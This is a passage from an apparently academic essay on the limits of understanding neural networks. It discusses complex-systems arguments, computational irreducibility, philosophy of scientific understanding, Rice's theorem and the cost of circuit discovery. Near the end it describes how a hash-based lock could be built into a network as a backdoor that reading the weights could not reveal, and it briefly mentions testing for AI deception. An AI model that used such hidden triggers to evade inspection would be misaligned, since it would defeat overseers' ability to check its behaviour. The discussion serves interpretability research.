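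Step 3 is correct about outward behaviour, as the two designs for an adder showed. It has less force for an artificial network, because researchers can also look inside and change any connection to see what happens.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on Rosen's account of modelling. A scientist encodes some aspects of a natural system as symbols, draws inferences from them by formal rules, and decodes the result into a prediction. The model succeeds if the prediction matches what the system does. For the adder, the scientist encodes three input voltages as 1, 1 and 0, infers that the total is 2, and decodes this as a high voltage on the carry wire and a low one on the sum wire. The scientist chooses the encoding, since neither the voltages nor the arithmetic determines it.

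In Rosen's terms, a system is simple if a computer could run every model of it. A complex system has models that no computer could run, and no single description or combination of partial descriptions fully captures its behaviour. Schierwagen assumes that the brain is complex and infers that it is non-decomposable, but he does not produce a non-computable model of it. His evidence about scattered functions doesn't show that the brain is complex in Rosen's sense, since a computer can run a program whose functions are scattered.

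This weakens Schierwagen's answer to the main opposing view. He cites the philosopher William Bechtel for the claim that non-decomposability is only a temporary failure of method, which better mathematics will remove. Schierwagen replies that non-decomposability is an intrinsic property of complex systems. Rosen's definition of a complex system makes that nearly true by stipulation, so Bechtel could accept it and still deny that the brain is complex in Rosen's sense.

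By Rosen's definition, a neural network running on a computer is almost certainly simple, like the 6502. This includes language models, however large. The network's weights and the rule for combining them form a single description that gives every output correctly, and a computer is already running it. A defender might reply that no computer can answer every question about what programs will eventually do, and count those questions as non-computable models. But the same is true of programs in general, including many that people understand. Including the network's human users in the system wouldn't help either, because the complexity might then come from the users.

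Schierwagen also thinks it clear that Rosen's complex systems correspond to the ones Herbert Simon would call non-decomposable. Simon's building shows why they need not. Suppose someone removes the insulation and installs fans, so that each of 100 equal cubicles exchanges heat with every other at the same rate r. The table of rates now has no blocks, and the building is not nearly decomposable into cubicles or rooms. Yet a computer can simulate it easily, and so can a person with a pencil. If T<sub>i</sub> is the temperature of cubicle i and T̄ is the average, then

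dT<sub>i</sub>/dt = r × Σ<sub>j</sub>(T<sub>j</sub> − T<sub>i</sub>) = 100r × (T̄ − T<sub>i</sub>)

Every cubicle approaches the average at the same speed, so one sentence explains the system even though every cubicle affects all the others. This works because the cubicles are all alike, unlike the units of a trained network. Researchers have to study a particular network to find out whether it has a helpful description of either sort.

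### Terabytes and paragraphs

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, reaches a similar conclusion about AI without relying on non-computable models. It describes AI models as complex systems in the ordinary scientific sense, with huge numbers of components and weak, nonlinear connections. Simon's rooms were easy to study separately because the connections between them were weak, but weak influences can add up when there are enough of them. A unit with ten thousand inputs may have an output that depends on their combined effect but hardly at all on any single input. Hendrycks and Hiscott think tracing a model's neurons and circuits is a mistake, much as it would be for meteorologists to trace every molecule in the atmosphere.

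They also argue that an advanced model is probably too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people can hold in mind might be a paragraph of under a kilobyte, at most a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

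Size alone is weak evidence that a system resists explanation, because a short rule can generate a vast amount of behaviour. A paragraph can explain the enormous table for adding two 32-digit binary numbers, though someone who had seen only the table might not guess it. The lack of a small replacement for a large model is only slightly better evidence, because training reduces errors rather than looking for the shortest description, and engineers could hardly write the short version before somebody had understood the long one.

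A paragraph still cannot plausibly reproduce everything a language model does. A model that can name the capital of every country must store the names somehow, and so must any explanation from which a reader could work out its answers. But an explanation need not reproduce every output. It could describe how the model finds a country's capital without listing the capitals. The one-paragraph limit is also arbitrary. Engineers understand the 6502 chip without keeping all 3,510 of its transistors in mind at once, because they can study one part at a time and look up the rest. The argument from size is therefore strongest if the model also has no separable parts, which is the point Levins and Schierwagen raised.

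Researchers could test part of the dispute. Some sceptics believe that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them do too, until they are useless to people. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes this view in order to answer it. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes description length as a measurable goal, so that a good explanation of a network is both faithful and short. If the shortest faithful explanations researchers could find grew much more slowly than the models, that would count against the sceptics' view.

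Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive about what a short explanation leaves out. They say that much of a model's complexity deals with rare cases that no simple rule gets right, and that these are often the dangerous ones. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months studying Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of internal components that seemed to carry out a particular task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved too. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron appeared to respond to one clear kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when the researchers used a different dataset.

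An explanation with such gaps may satisfy a curious scientist but not someone who needs a guarantee. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. However, people can tolerate such failures when they know where to expect them. For example, the arithmetic description of an adder fails when the chip overheats, so the manufacturer states a range of safe temperatures. Nobody can yet state a comparable range for most explanations of language models, and this is a more serious problem than the explanations' length.

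Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should keep trying to understand AI, but they prefer to start at a higher level, with an approach called representation engineering. In a common version, researchers record a network's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and subtract one average from the other to get a pattern across many neurons. They can then check for this pattern in new activations, or add it while the network runs to make the output more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep the same general behaviour after whole layers are removed, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any one component.

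If the approach works, networks have at least some properties that people can describe and use. The trouble with mechanistic interpretability would then come partly from its level of description, rather than from a general resistance to explanation. The two approaches also differ less sharply than the essay suggests, because many mechanistic researchers look for features that are patterns across many neurons.

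### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the bolder claim that whatever makes large language models better than expert systems cannot be expressed in rules. Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, were programs that applied if-then rules collected from human experts. Cheng argues that if people could fully explain a language model by rules they can read, those rules would amount to an expert system. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists.

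The step about expert systems is weak. The rules people wrote for those systems were less capable than language models, but this doesn't show that every possible set of readable rules would be. Experts in the 1980s could write down only what they knew how to say, while a researcher today can examine a working network and may find rules that no expert could have stated.

Cheng anticipates this reply and argues that the obstacle is one of principle. His example is Cook Ding, a skilled butcher in an ancient Chinese story. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle of the previous cut. Cheng thinks language, logic and mathematics cannot capture variables that continuously depend on one another, because all three work with discrete concepts.

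The heated building is a counterexample, because each temperature in it depends continuously on all the others, yet one equation describes them all. A language model on a digital computer is not truly continuous, because the computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. These objections leave only the claim that a readable set of rules for a language model might be far too long for anyone to use, which is less than Cheng wanted to establish. He accepts, however, that partial explanations are valuable, including for finding a model's most dangerous blind spots.

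### When running the system is the quickest way to predict it

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram bases his argument on the behaviour of cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, every cell takes a new value that depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. These three values can occur in eight combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. Some rules produce patterns so intricate that nobody knows how to find the millionth row without working out all the earlier ones. A process is computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists.

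In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) replaced neural networks with grids in which each position could follow either rule 4 or rule 146. He wanted a pattern that started from a single 1 and died out after exactly 50 steps. A program changed one position at random, kept the change if the result was no worse, and repeated this until it succeeded. Different runs found different solutions, most of which looked complicated. A person can get the same result by placing rule 146 at one well-chosen position, but the random search normally missed that solution.

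Wolfram concluded that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. He compared the outcome to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, where the only explanation for the pattern is that those stones were available. He therefore expects no general, understandable account of how trained systems work.

The experiment is good evidence that a search can produce an obscure solution even when a clear one exists. It is weaker evidence that the obscure solutions have no mechanism, because Wolfram judged this mostly from pictures. Pictures of the 6502's voltages might look just as shapeless to someone who did not know about adders. Wolfram also expects the processes to be irreducible but does not prove it.

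Irreducibility would limit prediction more than explanation. Someone who knows all eight entries of a cellular automaton's rule knows exactly why each cell takes its value, but may still have no quick way to predict the millionth row.

Even the limit on prediction applies only to predictions of every detail. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler rules that describe the automata coarsely. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and gave each block a single value, which discards some information. The simpler rule succeeds if two procedures always agree:

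- run the original automaton for several steps, then convert the cells into blocks
- convert the cells into blocks first, then run the simpler rule for one step

Rule 146, one of the two that Wolfram used, shows how this works. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 when it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. The resulting patterns look random, but three 1s in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. If we group the cells in threes and count a block as 1 only when all three of its cells are 1, then after three steps a block is 1 exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 1 at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, which is very easy to predict because every unbroken run of 1s shrinks from both ends. The small details remain as messy as before, but somebody interested only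 in the blocks can ignore them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether the other 16 have none or their computers were too slow to find them. With so many rules covered, the reply looks stronger than it is, because many of the 256 were easy to predict to begin with and rule 110 was the only one anyone had proved irreducible. One of rule 110's coarse descriptions merges just two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks. Another is simple but trivial, since it records only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first row. A coarse description can therefore exist without answering any question people care about. Wolfram makes the same point when he concedes that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of predictable behaviour.

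*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, applies irreducibility to advanced AI. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is usually to run it in that exact environment, and that data about its internals don't provide a faster way. The author expects simpler models to predict only a narrow range of things reliably. As a warning, the post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, which the author believes failed because of irreducibility.

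Several commenters disagreed. One compared the problem to AlphaZero, a chess program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Finding out whether an AI system is deceiving people requires this coarser kind of prediction. Running the system is a poor way to get it, because a test for harmful deception may give the system a chance to do the harm. Another commenter thought the argument would also imply that people can't predict one another, though they do so quite well from goals and habits. A third objected that calling a system "irreducible" makes predictability a yes-or-no question, when it is a matter of degree.

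The replies show that irreducibility does not rule out useful predictions, but they do not show that anyone can get such predictions from a network's internals. The post's author still doubted that researchers could do so in time.

### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Under their Explanatory View Hypothesis, neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand.

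Their argument starts from the fact that trained networks often succeed on examples that were not in their training data. A network trained on random answers can memorise them but learns nothing it can apply to new cases. One that succeeds on new cases must have learned some regularity in the data, and a regularity allows the data to be described more briefly. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. So a network that generalises has some internal structure, which gives researchers something definite to look for.

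An explanation can therefore predict every output and still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match those inside the network. An account of the two-unit adder in terms of XOR gates would get every sum right but would be unfaithful, because nothing inside that network computes a XOR b.

The argument makes it likely that a successful network has structure, but it doesn't show that the structure is simple enough for people to understand. A terabyte of weights may greatly compress the world and still be far more than anyone can grasp. An explanation can also exist without being much use. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a complete record of a network's calculations on an input is a valid explanation of its output, but not a good one. The record treats each input separately, so it doesn't show what different cases have in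 common.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that a network might depend on "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which no person could understand. They call the assumption that such concepts are few or unimportant the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless some version of this principle is true, but they offer no argument that it is. Their optimism therefore rests on an unproved premise about what people can understand, much as Schierwagen's pessimism rests on one about the brain.

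Some evidence favours the optimists. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, since nothing about them is hidden, but expect simple laws to emerge at a coarser level. They describe a 2024 experiment in which image generators with quite different designs produced nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point. If two networks with different weights do almost the same thing, many details of the weights must be irrelevant to what they do, and there is less to explain than the size of the file suggests. Simon, Kunin and colleagues caution that nobody knows how far such similarities extend, and that some depend on how one measures similarity.

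Simon and colleagues want a theory that leaves things out, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. Such a theory would mostly describe overall quantities, such as the rate at which performance improves with size, and they admit that it could not answer questions about meaning by itself. Wolfram also expects smooth regularities in large systems, but he doubts that they will reveal how the systems process information. The laws that Simon and colleagues describe do not yet prove him wrong.

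Researchers have also traced some trained behaviour to individual components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews work on GPT-2 Small, an early language model that can complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers found components that detect the repeated name, others that suppress it, and others that copy the remaining name into the answer. So parts that developed together sometimes have separate functions. The review warns that there is a large gap between this result and an explanation of planning or deception in the most advanced models.

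*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes part of that gap. Researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour without knowing whether others do too, and most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word) rather than behaviour that unfolds over a long text. Both problems could come from computations spread so widely that no small set of parts accounts for them, as Levins's description would suggest, or from methods that cover too little at once. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, take roughly the second view. They agree that dividing a system and studying the pieces has failed to show how the whole works, but they recommend coordinating several strategies from the life sciences to uncover its organisation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs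 a Logic of Inference*, also treat networks as complex systems, and attribute the recurring difficulties to how researchers reason from observations to mechanisms.

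## The case that understanding depends on the question and the investigator

An engineer can see from the adder's gate diagram that the circuit adds, while someone who has never learned about binary numbers can study the same diagram and see only gates. Whether the circuit is understandable therefore seems to depend on the person as well as the circuit, and probably also on the question that person is asking. If so, an explanation may fail because the investigators lack a skill or asked their question at the wrong level of description, rather than because of the data analysis or the artefact.

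### Intelligible to whom

In *From Explanation to Understanding*, the philosopher Henk de Regt (2019) defines scientific understanding in a way that makes it depend partly on the investigator. He says scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they can explain it in a way that fits the evidence, contains no contradiction and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists when they value it for qualities that help them use it, and whether a quality helps depends on their skills and background knowledge. For example, many physicists find a theory easier to use if they can visualise it, but others manage without pictures.

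A theory's ease of use matters because a theory rarely explains anything by itself. Boyle's law states that, at a fixed temperature, a gas's pressure doubles when its volume halves. To derive this law from the kinetic theory, which describes a gas as particles moving by Newton's laws, physicists had to choose which simplifications to make. They treated the molecules as points that do not attract one another. The theory does not determine that choice, and people need a feel for the theory to make it well.

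De Regt offers a test for this feel. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving particles can see that squeezing the container makes the particles hit the walls more often, which raises the pressure. He regards passing the test as sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility.

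The test also separates understanding from simulation. Suppose the carry wire between two adders is stuck at 0. An engineer knows at once that the answer will be right when there is nothing to carry and too small otherwise. Someone with only a simulator has to run it to find out. A researcher who claims to understand part of a neural network could take the same test by predicting roughly what a change will do before making it.

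### Opacity and the nature of the knower

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives two definitions of what people cannot see in a process:

- A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the ones that bear on whether and why to trust its result.
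- It is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if, given that person's nature, it is impossible for them to know all of those elements.

A course in digital electronics can remove the first kind of opacity, but no course will let a human check every step of a long computer simulation. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies the first definition to trained models, which have too many weights for anyone to follow directly how they are adjusted.

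The 6502 chip seems to be essentially opaque too, if every voltage counts as relevant. Its simulator produces far more data than a person could read, yet engineers understand the chip, so most of those voltages must be irrelevant to the questions engineers ask. Humphreys allows for this by saying that relevance depends on the kind of process, and that one mathematician may need a proof step that another finds too trivial to include. Someone asking why a program printed 7 can ignore the voltages inside the adder unless the adder is broken. Opacity therefore depends on the question as well as the knower, and a person can understand a process without knowing everything about it.

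Complete information about a system would not be enough for understanding either. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water and asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it produced. Humphreys also thinks that mathematical progress can remove some opacity. If mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can now solve, people could follow the steps from a model to its results.

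San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits these cases better than a yes-or-no definition. Alvarado (2021) disagrees with Humphreys more deeply, arguing in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from any limitation of the people involved.

This dispute matters less when an obstacle stops everybody. A shelf five metres up is out of reach only relative to human height, but a householder can fairly call it too high. De Regt concedes that some theories may be too complex for the human mind. If a network were like that, the claim that it resists explanation would be true for all practical purposes, even though a full statement of the claim would have to mention human limits.

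### What a mental model must answer to

Weinberg's tape and the chip's voltages are useless to someone without the right concepts, but the data still matter. In *Scientific understanding*, De Regt (2015) writes that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth, though he still requires an explanation to fit the evidence. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, thought that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston. No such substance exists, but De Regt thinks the theory gave them some understanding, because it provided a single account of burning, breathing and the way heated metals turn to powder.

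In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) gives a more exact account of what a mental model has to match. He printed six small pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each picture shows five black bars, ten dots wide and separated by white gaps of the same width, but random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If few dots are wrong, sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the dot-by-dot list.

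The saving depends on the noise. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about

900 × [−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)] bits.

That is about 73 bits when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 730 when 25 per cent are, and the full 900 when 50 per cent are, at which point the bars have disappeared.

The pattern can be real even if nobody finds the shorter description. Dennett points out that if someone writes each group of four dots as a single symbol, the bars become very hard to notice. The format and the observer's abilities affect whether the observer finds the pattern, but not whether it exists.

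Dennett's larger example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid. A cell comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and otherwise goes off. On a large enough grid, perhaps ten trillion cells, someone could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. A person who saw only the dots would learn almost nothing. Someone who guessed that the dots were playing chess could often predict the next move by thinking about chess, without working out trillions of cells. The guess is a mental model, and it is very useful, but only if the dots really are playing chess. Dennett illustrates this condition by comparing navigation off the coast of Maine using a nautical chart with navigation there using a road map of Kansas.

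Several mental models can pass this test at once. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series. One uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can get rich, so both patterns are real. He also describes two people who agree on everything an artefact will do but interpret it as different computing machines, and so disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes. He thinks the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Similarly, swapping the meanings of high and low voltage in the adder turned every NAND gate into a NOR gate.

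An investigator who interprets a system loosely enough can find any pattern in it. Someone could use a table to translate a stone's changing temperature into correct sums and claim that the stone adds numbers, but the sums would come from the table. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's, requiring that a short program be able to compute the interpretation. A program can read a high voltage as 1 in one line, but to interpret the stone it would have to include the whole table, with a row for every sum.

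These tests also bear on Williams and colleagues' view that researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by its usefulness, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. This view is closer to Dennett's than it sounds, because by his standard a division that keeps giving correct predictions in new cases captures a real pattern.

### Starting from behaviour

Investigators can have good concepts and still apply them at the wrong level. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that neuroscientists have done this by recording from neurons and switching them off before working out what the animal was doing. The paper distinguishes knowing that a circuit causes a behaviour from knowing what steps the circuit carries out.

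Their best example is the barn owl, which can find the source of a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could use this difference. Signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a row of detectors, and each detector fires only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the ears at times t<sub>L</sub> and t<sub>R</sub>, and the delays on the way to a detector are d<sub>L</sub> and d<sub>R</sub>, that detector fires when

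t<sub>L</sub> + d<sub>L</sub> = t<sub>R</sub> + d<sub>R</sub>

If the sound reaches the left ear 50 microseconds early, the detector with 50 microseconds of extra delay on the left fires. Which detector fires therefore shows where the sound came from. Later experiments on barn owls largely confirmed the scheme. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have come up with it by staining and recording from neurons alone.

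Gerbils solve the same problem as the owl with a different algorithm. So researchers can learn from an animal's behaviour what to look for, but they still have to examine its brain to find out which algorithm it uses. The owl is also a successful case chosen to support the argument, and nobody has counted how many theories based on behaviour led researchers to look for circuits that were not there.

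Krakauer and colleagues apply their argument to the 6502, which Jonas and Kording recorded while it ran games that nobody was playing. They think recording a full game and analysing it better would also have failed, because this would not have tested any hypothesis about behaviour. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the positions of the characters, the scores and the response to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces them.

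The advice to start with behaviour is less helpful for the chip than for the owl. The chip has no part for keeping score, because the program does that. The useful behaviour to study is how the chip responds to each instruction, but only someone who suspects that it follows instructions would study that. So an investigator already needs some idea of which behaviour matters.

Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, argue against the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who wants researchers to begin with brain mechanisms and base their vocabulary for describing the mind on them. Researchers can ask what mechanism lets the owl locate sounds. Or they can start with some cells whose inputs arrive along fibres of steadily varying length and ask what the cells are a mechanism for. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have measured the fibres so carefully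 without already having a function in mind.

Poeppel and Adolfi find the same thing in Buzsáki's own work. He describes in detail the ripples of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and then interprets them as a way to search past experience for future options. That interpretation comes from psychology. They call this pattern an "implementation sandwich", with a layer of hardware between two layers of function. They also deny that evidence about hardware is always more trustworthy, and quote Richard Dawkins's remark that the main principles of genetics were inferred long before anyone thought seriously about the gene's molecular structure.

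They accept that research can succeed when it starts from the hardware. They argue only against giving hardware priority, and this limited argument is persuasive. For a trained network, it suggests that a list of components found by searching the weights will mean little until somebody has a hypothesis about how they contribute to the network's behaviour.

### Understanding the recipe instead of the network

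Two years after the chip study, Kording returned to the problem with Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture (the layout of the units), the objective (the measure of error) and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. People understand this code well enough to teach it and to invent useful variations. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording said that nobody could explain how these weights classify a picture as a cat or a dog.

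They think the difference is how far each can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. In Go, if a game has about 800 moves with 100 plausible choices at each, there are 100<sup>800</sup> = 10<sup>1600</sup> plausible games. A fact that rules out half of them still leaves about 10<sup>1599.7</sup>. This calculation understates the power of rules, because a player can apply a rule at every move. Halving the choices each time would leave about 10<sup>1359</sup> games. That is still far too many to enumerate, but as with noughts and crosses, a large number of games does not rule out a short strategy.

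Their argument from knowledge is stronger. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Like the names of capital cities, these facts don't follow from any short principle, so a learner has to get them from the world. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and probably know a good deal about each. Lillicrap and Kording therefore divide an account of a network into short principles and a much larger body of data. They doubt that a summary like temperature could describe a brain as well as it describes a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique.

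Trained weights are sometimes more compressible than this suggests. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time and then suddenly succeeds on new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, as if a general rule had replaced the stored answers. This helps where there is a rule to learn, but not in a case like the balloons.

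Understanding the recipe is useful to someone who wants to build the next network, but a hospital may need to know whether the network it already has will miss a rare tumour. The objective shows what training rewarded. The training data may reveal that no such tumour was among the examples, which is a good reason to worry. But two networks with the same code and data can start from different random weights and end up treating an unusual scan differently. The final weights W depend on all three:

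W = T(code, data, random start)

T stands for the whole training process. In principle, an engineer who has the code, the data and the random start can reproduce W exactly, but only by running the training again. This produces a second copy of the network the hospital wanted explained.

Lillicrap and Kording write that without the recipe, a network's architecture and weights are not very useful except for the exact task the network already performs. The hospital cares only about that task. The image generators that produced nearly identical pictures suggest that the recipe may still predict typical behaviour quite well, but the hospital is worried about the exceptions.

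Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether people will one day find a readable description of trained networks, whether somebody will prove this impossible, or whether only a superhuman AI could understand the networks, and they do not claim to have solved the hospital's problem. They say a good description would let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. The two-unit adder meets this standard, but the standard is very high for anything larger, and the hospital could manage with a description that falls short of it.

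### Whether this view changes the subject

Critics can object that people who hold this view never have to admit defeat. Researchers who cannot explain a network's weights can say that they should have asked about its training, its behaviour, or whatever else they can explain. Krakauer and colleagues accuse technique-driven neuroscientists of something similar, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described as answering an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. The same accusation would apply to anyone who offered the hospital an account of the learning rule. Interpretability researchers who turn from explaining whole networks to more practical goals also need to answer it.

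The history of chemistry shows that changing the question can be progress, but can also leave the old question unanswered. Phlogiston chemists wanted to explain the properties of substances, and they had an account of why metals are all shiny and conduct electricity. Antoine Lavoisier asked instead what substances are made of and how much they weigh. His oxygen theory explained why metals get heavier when they turn to powder, which had been a problem for the older theory, but not why metals have properties in common. According to de Regt, chemists had no new explanation of that until the electron theory of metals at the end of the nineteenth century. Lavoisier was right to change the question, but a chemist in 1800 would have been wrong to dismiss the old one as meaningless.

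Changing the question is therefore a fair response to failure only if the new answer lets the people who asked the old question do what they wanted. Someone who wants to know whether a gas tank will burst loses nothing by asking about pressure instead of molecules. But if the hospital asks about the network and gets an explanation of the recipe, its question is still unanswered.

De Regt's account faces a version of the same objection. A review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that his notion of "context" includes too much to be illuminating, though it credits him with a more specific test. De Regt agrees that a theory can become intelligible once people learn to use it, but replies that some theories are still more intelligible than others in a given context, and that his test about recognising consequences can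 show whether a particular group finds a theory intelligible.

The reply works for claims of success, since people either can or cannot anticipate what a system will do. It works less well for claims of failure, because anyone can say that people haven't yet learned the necessary skill, just as defenders of the methods view can always promise a better technique. Researchers can avoid this problem by saying in advance who should understand which network and what those people should be able to predict without running it. If the predictions fail, the explanation has failed for those people and that question, even if another group later does better.

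## What has been proved about limits on understanding programs and networks

Repeated failure to understand a system cannot prove that it is beyond understanding, but a theorem might. Computer scientists have proved that some questions about programs have no general method for answering them, and that others probably have none that would finish in a reasonable time. These theorems apply even to people who can read every line of a program or every weight in a network, so the limits are not caused by missing data.

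### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as printing a 7. This holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program prints a 7. To find out whether some program P stops, someone could write a second program that runs P, hides P's output, and then prints a 7. The second program prints a 7 exactly when P stops, so the procedure could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. A similar construction works for other properties of behaviour.

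Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program. People often prove things about particular programs, and anyone can check the eight rows of the one-bit adder's truth table to show that it adds.

Rice's theorem also concerns programs that may run forever. A trained network has a fixed size, takes inputs of limited length and does a limited number of calculations on each one. Somebody could in principle run it on every possible input and record the results in a table, which would answer any question about its behaviour. In practice, there are too many inputs. A network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 dots has 2<sup>784</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A language model that could write itself unlimited notes and read them back might come under the theorem again, but no real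 computer has unlimited memory. For real networks, the question is whether there is a way to get the answer with less computation than filling in the table.

### A program that people can read but not predict

Sometimes nobody can find a cheaper way, even when the program is short and clear. A hash function scrambles its input and produces an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 binary digits. Suppose a programmer picks 256 digits at random, computes their hash, stores it as s and destroys the original digits. The programmer then writes a program that takes a 256-digit input x and does two things:

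1. compute the hash of x
2. accept x if the hash equals s, and otherwise reject it

A reader can follow every line of the program. The hash function uses only simple operations, such as adding numbers and shifting and XORing bits, and a person could work through its 64 rounds on paper. But the reader cannot find any input that the program accepts. Cryptographers know of no practical method much better than trying inputs one at a time, and there are 2<sup>256</sup> of them, about 10<sup>77</sup>. A computer that tried a billion billion inputs a second would need about 10<sup>59</sup> seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

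A person can know a program's mechanism completely and still be unable to predict everything it will do, as with some of Wolfram's cellular automata. The reader of this program can predict that it will reject a random input, explain any decision it makes, and change one line so that it accepts everything. They also pass de Regt's test, because they can foresee the program's typical behaviour without running it. They lack one fact, which a programmer who had kept the digits would still know.

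That fact may be the only one that matters to someone who has to rule out rare bad behaviour. Units in a network can act as logic gates, so an engineer could build the same lock into a network that behaves normally on every other input. No technique for reading weights would reveal the input that opens the lock unless somebody broke the hash function. But a researcher who recognised the hash calculation could report that the network contained a lock and remove it, so knowing the mechanism would give them control even if they could not fully predict the network's behaviour.

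Cryptographers believe SHA-256 is hard to reverse because years of attacks have failed, not because anyone has proved it.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Complexity theory gives a precise meaning to "too much computation", mostly by comparing problems with one another. A method counts as fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is in the class P if a fast method solves it, and in NP if a fast method can check a proposed solution, such as a candidate input for the lock. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem has a fast method that solves every case.

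Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classified questions about circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks that also form part of language models. One question is whether, for a given network, a single input and a number u, some set of at most u units would give the same output if all other units were switched off. This problem is NP-complete.

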